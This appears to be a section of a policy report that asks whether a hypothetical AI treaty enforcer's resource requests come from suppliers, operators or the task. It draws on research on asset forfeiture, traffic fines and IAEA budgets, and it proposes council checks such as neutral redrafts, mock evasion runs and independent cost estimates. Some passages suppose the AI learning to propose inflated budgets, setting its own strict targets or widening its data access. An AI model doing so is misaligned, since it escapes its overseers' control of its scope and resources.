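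These suppliers have good reason to help the bureau promote its services. Suppose a campaign persuades the sponsor that every inspection is worth 10 more than it had thought, so that a rises from 200 to 210. The bureau expands from 166.7 inspections to 180, and the suppliers' surplus rises from 3,472 to 4,050. They would gain from the campaign if it cost them less than 578. Niskanen expected the main interest in continuing a bureau, "or a war", to come from the bureau itself and from these suppliers. He added that legislatures dominated by suppliers' interests would understandably prefer bureaus to other arrangements.

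The argument applies better to some of an AI enforcer's suppliers than to others. A cloud company that rents out ordinary computing time can usually sell the same hours to someone else at about the same price, so it gains little from the enforcer's business unless it has spare capacity or charges well above cost. A company that makes tamper-proof cameras for treaty inspections may have only one buyer, as may a developer that has spent years fitting its AI to the enforcer's mandate. By Niskanen's reasoning, these two should campaign hardest for a larger enforcer.

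The council could try to remove the suppliers' interest by bargaining harder, but this might not save any money. In Niskanen's model, when a bureau pays each supplier only the minimum it would accept, the suppliers' surplus falls to zero and the bureau spends the savings on more output. In the inspection example, it would carry out 200 inspections instead of 166.7, and its budget would rise from 19,444 to 20,000.

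### When police keep what they seize

American police forces offer a way to test whether enforcers focus on the work that brings them money. Under civil asset forfeiture, police can take cash, cars and other property they suspect is connected with a crime, even if the owner is never convicted. Many states let them keep much of the proceeds. A treaty enforcer would be in a similar position if it could add impounded chips to its own computing power.

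Baicker and Jacobson (2004), in *Finders Keepers*, collected records of seizures in five states whose laws gave police different shares of the proceeds. When the share was 10 percentage points higher, police seized about 19 cents more per resident each year, and a further 9 cents in states where county governments took little of the money back. Together, the two effects equal about a quarter of the average, which was $1.14 per resident. But the states didn't change their sharing rules during the study, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

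Counties often took the money back. For each dollar police seized through a federal program that returned up to 80 percent of the proceeds, the county cut its contribution to the police budget by at least a dollar the next year. That estimate became less certain when Baicker and Jacobson allowed each state its own trend. Counties with deficits cut more. Most of the money went to courts and prisons, so the county often gained more from the seizures than the police did.

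Police might also have seized more because they saw budget cuts coming. To check, Baicker and Jacobson used mayoral elections, which tend to raise police spending for reasons unrelated to crime. An extra dollar of police budget reduced seizures by about 6 cents, so police did use seizures to make up for tight budgets, but only slightly.

The chance to keep the money also affected whom the police pursued. In states where they kept more of it, a smaller share of drug arrests was for selling and a larger share for possession. Baicker and Jacobson mention that New York City police in the 1980s put roadblocks on the southbound lanes of a highway, where they could catch buyers carrying cash, instead of the northbound lanes, where they could catch sellers carrying drugs. If an enforcer's operators could keep the chips they impounded, they might likewise prefer to raid the data center with the newest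 chips over the one with the most dangerous training run.

In *To Serve and Collect*, Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok (2019) ran a larger test with 31 million arrests by 4,874 police departments in 36 states. They asked whether local budget deficits affected arrests differently in states where police could keep at least half of what they seized. The difference was significant for drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people, but not for drug arrests as a whole. In their full model, deficits were associated with fewer drug arrests of Black people where police could not keep the proceeds, and with almost no change where they could. This suggests that forfeiture money did more to protect a profitable kind of policing from cuts than to cause new arrests.

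Makowsky and colleagues also explain why police can let revenue guide their enforcement more for some crimes than for others. Victims report burglaries, and the public judges police by how many they solve. Most drug offenses go unreported, so the number on record depends on how hard the police look. Hidden training runs are similar, so a council that saw detected breaches rise could not easily tell whether cheating or searching had increased.

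Kelly and Kole (2016) found weaker effects in *The Effects of Asset Forfeiture on Policing*. They found some statistical evidence that police respond to forfeiture, but judged the effects "very weak" in economic terms. Reason's *Civil Forfeiture Does Not Seem To Reduce Drug Use* reports a later estimate by Kelly that forfeiture activity rises by 11 to 12 percent when unemployment rises by one percentage point. Both findings can be true, because police may seize more in hard times even if forfeiture has little effect on policing overall.

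Enforcement motivated by money may still be useful. *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2021) used differences between state laws to study the 1984 act that created the federal sharing program, and found that crime fell by about 17 percent after the act passed. But *Research Finds Forfeiture Does Not Reduce Crime*, from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against forfeiture, reports that New Mexico removed the financial incentive in 2015 with no effect on crime or police effectiveness. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) found that police solve fewer violent and property crimes in cities that rely more on fees. Because the evidence is divided, a council that discovered a selfish motive behind a request would still have to find out whether the extra cameras were worth having.

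### When a city needs the money

Studies of traffic fines show more clearly who wants the extra enforcement. Makowsky and Stratmann (2007), in *Political Economy at Any Speed*, examined speeding stops in Massachusetts over two months in 2001. Towns there keep half of speeding fines, and state law limits how much they can raise in property tax unless voters approve more. In towns where voters had refused, local officers were 28 percentage points more likely to fine a speeding driver instead of giving a warning. Out-of-town drivers, who cannot vote there, accounted for the increase.

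State troopers, who work for the state and not the town, responded much less to these votes, though the difference was only marginally significant. The local officers didn't keep the fines themselves. In Makowsky and Stratmann's explanation, the pressure starts with the elected town board, which appoints the police chief, who evaluates officers partly by how many tickets they write. Something similar happened in Ferguson, Missouri, where federal investigators reported in 2015 that city officials routinely urged the police chief to raise more revenue through enforcement.

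*Police issue more traffic tickets when cities need revenue* (Mughan and Singla, 2023) describes a cleaner test from Indiana. Cities there finish their budgets before they learn how much property tax they can collect, and some lose as much as 48 percent of what they planned for. A city with its own court keeps a large part of its ticket revenue, while in a city without one the money goes to the county and the state. After an unexpected loss, police wrote more tickets only in cities that kept the revenue. Judges also waited three fewer days to suspend the license of a driver who had not paid for each one percent increase in a city's need for revenue.

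By the test of origin, the extra tickets in Indiana seem to come from the rule about who keeps the money. Police in both kinds of city had the same power to write tickets, and both kinds of city lost revenue, but police wrote the extra tickets only where the city stood to gain.

Enforcement that grows when revenue falls may not shrink when revenue recovers. Garrett and Wagner (2009), in *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror*, studied North Carolina counties from 1990 to 2003 and found significantly more tickets in the year after revenue fell, but no drop in the years after it rose. Over several such cycles, a treaty body's activity could climb in steps even if its income ended where it began.

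This evidence all comes from enforcers that bring in money, whereas a treaty enforcer would mostly spend it. The studies show that enforcement shifts in favor of whoever profits from it, but not that police chiefs ask for larger budgets than they need. The comparison would be much closer if the enforcer could keep impounded chips or pay its costs out of fines on data centers.

### Who has asked for AI in government

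In one recent American case, the push for AI came from above. In April 2025, the White House budget office told every federal agency to speed up its use of AI and remove barriers to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. By April 2026, the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses, half of them in operation or on trial. Agencies classified 445 as high-impact, meaning the AI can shape a decision with legal or material consequences for someone. The Justice Department reported 114 of these and the Department of Homeland Security 55.

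The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact uses, nearly four times as many as Homeland Security, although both had received the same directive. The difference must come from something else, such as their work, their officials or the companies that sell to them. The inventory can't show whether AI companies had lobbied for the directive.

Spending on military AI raises the same problem. The Defense Department awarded $800 million in AI contracts in July 2025. Rozenshtein links the government's enthusiasm to competition with China, which both parties in Washington regard as a threat. The companies that won the contracts gained from them, but that does not mean the demand started with the companies. To establish where it started, an investigator would need to know what officials had planned to buy before the companies approached them.

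### Why operators might prefer a quiet enforcer

Many agency heads say in surveys that they don't want their agencies to expand, and some of an AI enforcer's operators might feel the same way, since an enforcer that reports very little would be much more comfortable to run. Every reported breach would oblige the Director-General to accuse a company, and perhaps the government behind it. In the treaty example, many of the data centers are in the two countries whose governments could recall the Director-General.

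Elected enforcers do seem to avoid confrontation when it could hurt them. *Playing politics with traffic fines*, a 2025 study of 57 California counties over four election cycles, found that revenue from traffic fines was 9 percent lower per resident in years when the county elected its sheriff. The vast majority of local governments also collect very little from fines and forfeitures. The Reason Foundation's *Recommendations for Reform* counts 275 jurisdictions, in 25 states, where the total exceeded 10 percent of general revenue in 2023.

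But an operator can want both an enforcer that reports little and a large budget. The California sheriffs collected less in fines before elections, but that doesn't mean they asked for less money. A Director-General might welcome more compute and prestige while setting the AI to report only the most obvious breaches. Operators who do want a cheap system might instead leave the enforcer without cameras it needs, and the council could mistake this for thrift.

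### When the AI drafts the request its operators want

An AI enforcer would probably write the first draft of its own budget request, since it would have the best records of what it had used. If the Director-General tells it to make the strongest possible case for 20 percent more compute, it can produce a detailed technical argument in minutes. The council may then mistake what the Director-General wants for what the AI found. To check, the council could have the same AI redraft the request under a neutral instruction, such as to estimate the least compute that would maintain the current detection rate. If the new draft doesn't include the 20 percent increase, the increase came from the operators.

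Operators can also inflate a request without telling the AI what to write. Suppose the AI's forecast varies each time someone asks, following a bell curve with an average of zero growth and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A Director-General who asks ten times and forwards the highest forecast will request about 8 percent more compute on average. If the council approved this every year, the enforcer's compute would double in about ten years, even though the AI's forecasts were unbiased. The council could prevent this by asking for every forecast or by running the forecast itself.

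A mixed origin is harder to untangle if the AI learns from its operators' choices. If the developer trains the enforcer on which drafts the Director-General approved, the AI may learn to propose larger budgets. Replacing the Director-General would then not remove the demand, because the AI would keep making it. The demand would now come from the AI by the test of origin, even though its operators had put it there. Retraining the AI would remove the demand only if the new operators did not reward the same habit.

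### How to recognize and reduce demands from operators

If the enforcer's requests came from its operators, the requests would follow the operators' interests more closely than the needs of the task. The enforcer might ask for more compute shortly before the supplier's contract came up for renewal, even if it already had more readings than it could use and needed better cameras. Requests would also tend to stay high after the reason for them had passed, as traffic tickets did in North Carolina.

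The council could test this, as Indiana's courts did by accident. It could pay the supplier by usage at half of the monitored sites, chosen at random, and a fixed fee at the other half, with the same AI monitoring both. If requests grew faster at the sites paid by usage, the payment terms would explain the difference. Growth at both kinds of site would need another explanation.

To reduce such demands, the council could separate the people who request resources from those who gain from the requests. A company that sells compute should not also forecast how much the enforcer needs. Mughan and Singla recommend denying or limiting local governments' access to ticket revenue. Impounded chips could create a similar incentive, and giving them to the council instead of the enforcer might only shift that incentive to the council, since town boards and county governments were often the ones who benefited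 from police revenue. It would be safer to pass the proceeds to a body with no say over the enforcer, or to lock the chips away.

Banning pressure on enforcers without removing the gain behind it has worked less well. An analysis of pedestrian stops in New York City, described by the Reason Foundation, found minimal evidence that a wider ban on quotas reduced stops before protests and lawsuits brought more scrutiny. Partial limits are also easy to get around. Georgia caps the revenue that towns can raise from speeding tickets, but not from other violations. Makowsky and colleagues cite evidence that when states make their forfeiture laws stricter, police send more seizures through the federal program. If a council limited what the enforcer's supplier could earn from compute, but not from cameras or software, it should expect the next request to be for one of those.

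## Could the demand come from neither the AI nor its operators?

An enforcer's job can grow, increasing its requests for resources, even if the AI is indifferent and the operators are honest. Two existing bodies with narrow mandates suggest what this growth looks like. The safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and the test-ban organization in Vienna monitors the world for nuclear explosions.

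### When there is more to watch

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of new chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to another of Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, if an enforcer had to analyze a fixed share of all AI computing, its work would grow nearly sevenfold in two years.

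The enforcer's costs would probably grow more slowly, partly because each new chip is more powerful than the last. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while their computing power doubled, so a register that counts chips would have needed only 65 percent more new entries for them. One huge site is also easier to find than many small ones, and Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The enforcer's own computing should also get cheaper. If its price halved every year, 2.6 times as much analysis would cost only 30 percent more. A treaty that limited training runs might also slow the growth in AI computing.

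Nuclear inspectors have had much longer to adjust. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, the head of the safeguards department says the amount of nuclear material under safeguards had grown 24 percent since 2010, or less than 3 percent a year. At that rate, it would take about 35 years to grow as much as AI computing did in one.

The amount of material kept rising between 2018 and 2024, but the numbers of sites and visits were about the same in both years. In 2018, inspectors made 3,011 field verifications, and 1,314 facilities and other locations were under safeguards. For 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites. Visits are an imperfect measure of need, however, because they also depend on how many inspectors the agency can afford.

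Member states have kept that number down. The agency grew rapidly in the 1970s, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty required many new safeguards agreements, and some states worried that it would become too large. In 1985, the Geneva Group of major donors called for "zero real growth", which allows budgets to rise only with inflation. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2013) said this policy still conflicted with the agency's need for resources. WTTL's *Antiproliferation GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA* describes a US government audit which found that the agency does not pay inspectors from voluntary contributions, so its regular budget limits their number.

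According to the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the agency proposed zero real growth, but its members allowed no increase even for inflation. The table below gives operating budgets for verification in millions of euros. The last column shows work that has no regular funding, for which the agency hopes to find donors.

| Verification work | 2025 budget | 2026 budget | Unfunded in 2026 |
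|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 150.0 | 150.1 | 33.5 |
| Other verification | 3.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 | 18.0 | 1.6 |
| Total | 171.4 | 171.4 | 40.2 |

The agency had estimated that it needed 3.8 percent more each year to keep up with prices, or about €6.5 million more for verification in 2026. It now has to do a growing job with less purchasing power. But the unfunded €40.2 million comes from the agency's own list of what it would like to do, so we can't use it to determine how much the job requires.

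The demand persisted after the states refused to pay. *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), from VCDNP, a research center in Vienna, shows that the unfunded parts of the IAEA's budget have grown since 2018. In the agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the safeguards department lists 17 top priorities for outside support and considers seeking voluntary contributions from private companies. Operators would look for other donors whether they faced a growing task or wanted a bigger department.

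Past growth also creates later costs. The department has about 55,600 pieces of equipment and other assets, which cost more than €259 million. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) forecasts that, starting in the late 2020s, replacing them will cost more than the department has historically received for replacements. An AI enforcer's cameras would wear out too, so a council that approves forty cameras this year would later face a request to replace them.

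### When the evaders improve

An enforcer may need more resources even if the number of data centers stays the same. In the earlier sensor example, 46 sensors gave a 99 percent chance of detecting an illegal training run. Suppose evaders learn to mask their power use and heat, so each sensor becomes 20 percent less effective every year. The figures below are an original calculation.

| Time | Sensors needed for 99% detection | Detection with only 46 sensors |
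|---|---|---|
| Now | 46 | 99.0% |
| After one year | 58 | 97.5% |
| After two years | 72 | 94.7% |
| After three years | 90 | 90.5% |

Any honest, competent AI or Director-General would request about 25 percent more each year. If the council refused every increase, the chance of missing a run would rise from one in 100 to almost one in ten.

Some kinds of evasion help the enforcer. An evader who splits a run across ten small clusters gives the enforcer ten chances to find one. If finding one cluster is enough and the chances are independent, the enforcer needs only a 37 percent chance at each cluster to have a 99 percent chance overall. Splitting helps the evader only if it makes each cluster much harder to find. The council should therefore ask how a new trick changes the chance of detection, not just whether evaders have a new trick.

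The best-known expansion of nuclear inspectors' access came after Iraq evaded inspection. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that the country had hidden a nuclear weapons program while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The agency's staff drew up proposals for wider access, and in 1997 its Board of Governors, which consists of member states, approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that accept it give inspectors more information and let them visit more places, including some with no declared nuclear material.

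The staff and their sponsor both sought this access, but Iraq's deception gave them the reason. If Iraq had declared everything, the proposals would probably not have come when they did. The staff might still have made them later, so the timing is all that can clearly be attributed to Iraq's deception.

The agency and its member states have both continued to promote the protocol. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, proposed that the Director General make "intensified efforts" to get states to accept it, and the agency sends staff to encourage them. Some members also campaign for it. The UAE Mission to the UN (2025) urged every state without a protocol to adopt one and called for the agency to have the resources it needs. By June 2025, 144 states had protocols in force, while 47 others with safeguards agreements did not.

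Inspectors have used some of the new access sparingly. "Complementary access" lets them enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two hours. They used it 183 times in 2018, in about 6 percent of their field verifications.

An AI enforcer might expand its access with much less resistance than the IAEA, which needed each state's consent to a protocol and still has to send inspectors in person. An enforcer that can already log in to an electricity company's meter data needs no such consent or visit. The nuclear case helps explain why an enforcer might want wider access, but it would be a poor guide to how quickly an AI could get it.

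More money also cannot solve every problem that evasion causes. The IAEA concluded that Iran had not declared nuclear activities at three locations, and it could not determine whether the material involved was still outside safeguards. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors lost access to some of them. In July, the IAEA (2025) told Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue, because the agency aims to detect the diversion of enough for a weapon within a month. By January 2026, the IAEA (2026) was warning that without reports and access it could not conclude that no material had been diverted. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats ruled out normal safeguards. A larger inspection budget would not have opened those sites, just as more compute would not help an AI enforcer whose owner-supplied camera feed had stopped.

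### When the sponsor asks for more

A sponsor can create a demand and then refuse to pay for it. In November 2025, months after member states agreed to freeze the IAEA's budget, the agency's Board passed a resolution specifying what it had to verify and report about Iran. In its *U.S. Statement*, the United States welcomed the resolution as a "clear implementation and reporting mandate". The extra work may not have cost much, but the Board required it.

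A broader example in the budget table is "other verification," which includes tasks such as checking arms control agreements. The agency takes on these tasks when states ask for them and the Board approves. The regular budget covers only about 40 percent of their planned cost in 2026. If the agency asks for the rest, the council of states has little reason to accuse the staff of inventing the work.

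A treaty council could also raise the detection standard without adding a new task. In the earlier example, moving from 99 to 99.9 percent detection took 23 more sensors. The council might make such a change in a single meeting after a narrow escape, and the enforcer's next request would look like sudden empire-building to anyone who didn't know about the change.

### A treaty that lists its own sensors

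The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 limits the growth of its monitoring network by naming every station in an annex. The annex lists 170 seismic stations, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 that detect sound underwater, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles. These 321 stations and 16 laboratories make up the whole network. The treaty's organization can recommend improvements, but it cannot add a station unless the states agree.

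The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but it does not specify what share of them the network must detect. If a country learned to test smaller or better-hidden devices, more of its tests might escape detection, but the list of stations would stay the same. The organization would still need money to maintain and replace the stations, but it would have much less basis for claiming that the treaty required a larger network.

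The states wrote room for growth even into this mandate. When the treaty enters into force, 40 of the 80 air-sampling stations must be able to detect noble gases, such as the xenon that leaks from underground tests. Member states must then consider a plan for equipping the rest. A later request for that equipment would originate mainly with the states that negotiated the treaty.

A similar list would work less well for an AI enforcer. Seismic stations can monitor the Earth for decades, but which AI data center is the largest has changed several times since 2024. A list of sites drawn up when the treaty was signed could be badly out of date within a year. The list would also have to cover compute, records and logins, because an enforcer limited only in its sensors could look for substitutes.

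### Who decided how good the enforcement must be?

A growing workload creates a demand for more resources only if somebody expects the enforcer to keep performing at a certain level. If the council told the enforcer to watch as many sites as $10 million will pay for, new data centers would reduce the share of sites it watches without increasing its budget.

The growth and the standard are both origins under the test of origin, because removing either would remove the request. Someone chose the standard and could have chosen a lower one, so it is misleading to treat "the task requires it" as an explanation that involves no one's choices.

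Even a council that wants to keep its standard unchanged has to decide whether that means a constant detection rate or a constant number of missed runs. Suppose evaders attempt 100 illegal runs a year and the enforcer catches 99 percent of them, missing one on average. If attempts rise to 250 and the detection rate stays the same, it will miss two or three. To keep the average at one, it has to catch 99.6 percent, which takes 55 sensors instead of 46. A mandate only to "maintain effective enforcement" would support either number of sensors, and the operators would probably decide which to request.

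The IAEA's staff make some choices of this kind. They estimate how long each state would take to obtain material for a weapon by each possible route, and classify the routes as near term (up to two years), medium term (more than two and up to five years) or long term (more than five years). Shorter routes and more sensitive materials get more frequent checks. The safeguards department then sets a goal for how well it must cover each route and a target for detecting each step. The safeguards agreements call for it to concentrate on the most dangerous material but do not contain these targets.

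When the department says it needs more inspectors to meet its targets, the demand may therefore come partly from the people who set those targets. So far, the staff do not seem to have used the targets to expand. By June 2025, they had applied a revised method to 45 states, and the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all of them. But the department had to keep the work within its existing resources, so we cannot tell what targets it would have chosen with a larger budget.

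An AI enforcer might set such targets itself. If the council asked it to "cover the most dangerous routes adequately" and the AI decided that this meant 99.99 percent detection, the resulting request would come partly from the AI, since a different AI might have chosen 99 percent. The council can attribute a request to the task alone only if it first wrote down a standard that leaves little to interpret.

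### How to check that the task requires it

A self-interested official would also say that the task requires a bigger budget. In World Nuclear News' *Amano calls for funding for IAEA safeguards activities*, Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, asked for "a modest real budget increase", saying that demand for legally required work was growing much faster than the budget. He may well have been right, but we can't tell from his appeal alone.

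Amano's successor kept the proposed budget for 2025 within zero real growth, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025*. An official who expects a refusal may not ask for more, so the difference does not show that the work had stopped growing or that the successor wanted less.

Outside reviews help only if their information also comes from outside. The US audit relied on IAEA officials for much of what it reported about the agency's budget problems. The agency also largely evaluates for itself whether its safeguards have worked, using internal documents and departmental committees. These reviews may be done carefully and honestly, but they cannot reassure someone who suspects the agency of exaggerating its needs.

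A treaty council could start with measures of workload that the enforcer does not control. For example, Epoch AI bases its estimates of computing capacity on chip sales, which an enforcer cannot inflate by opening more files. The council should choose its measure before the request arrives, because different measures can support different budgets. An IAEA official seeking more money could cite the growth in nuclear material, while a donor hoping to spend less could cite the number of sites, which has barely changed.

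Evasion is harder to measure, because successful evaders don't report themselves. The council could pay a separate team to stage mock training runs, with the data center owners' consent, and try to hide them from the enforcer. The share that the enforcer found would estimate its detection rate on its present budget, though the test would miss any evasion method the team hadn't thought of. The team should not earn more when the enforcer fails, because that would give it its own reason to make the problem look worse.

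Someone with no stake in the budget could then combine these measurements with the price of cameras and compute. Suppose the enforcer asks for 50 percent more. Outside records show 20 percent more sites to watch, and the mock runs suggest that each site now takes 10 percent more resources. Together these justify an increase of 32 percent (1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32), which leaves 18 percentage points unexplained.

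The council should also ask how precise the estimate is. If the true cost could be 10 percent higher than estimated, the task might justify an increase of up to 45 percent, still less than the enforcer wants. If it could be 20 percent higher, the task might justify up to 58 percent, and the whole request could be honest. An independent estimate can expose a large exaggeration, but it will often leave smaller ones in doubt.

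### What an observer would see, and what would help

If the demands came from the task, they would follow events outside the enforcer. Requests for more monitoring would rise with the number of chips or data centers, and would fall if companies closed sites or the treaty slowed their growth. If evaders got better at hiding, the enforcer would request different equipment, such as heat sensors once evaders had learned to disguise their power use. If a council voted for a higher standard, requests would jump soon afterward. AIs from different companies, working under different operators, should also ask for roughly the same increase when they have the same targets and data. If they didn't, something other than the task would have to explain the difference.

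The detection rate measured by the outside team should fall after a refusal if the enforcer's forecasts are right. The council would have good reason to doubt those forecasts if the enforcer kept finding the same share of the mock runs for several years on a frozen budget. The IAEA's long budget freeze is harder to interpret this way because nobody knows how many hidden nuclear activities the agency has missed.

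The council could reduce these demands by making the job easier. The IAEA works with states on "safeguards by design", which means planning for inspections while a nuclear facility is still being designed. Data center owners could similarly leave room for inspectors' cameras and arrange their chips so that one camera covers many of them. Better software can also save labor. At seven Canadian facilities, the IAEA now uses AI to help review surveillance images, which has substantially reduced the time inspectors spend on this work.

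The council could also limit the demand it creates by requiring an independent cost estimate before it votes on any new duty and by giving each duty an expiry date. A fee on each registered chip would make the companies that create the work pay for it, provided the enforcer did not keep the money.

If the work still grows faster than the money, the enforcer will have to cut back on some checks. The council could decide in advance that the enforcer should reduce checks on small clusters before large ones. If it freezes the budget without making that choice, the operators or the AI will have to make it, and the council may not find out which sites they have stopped watching.
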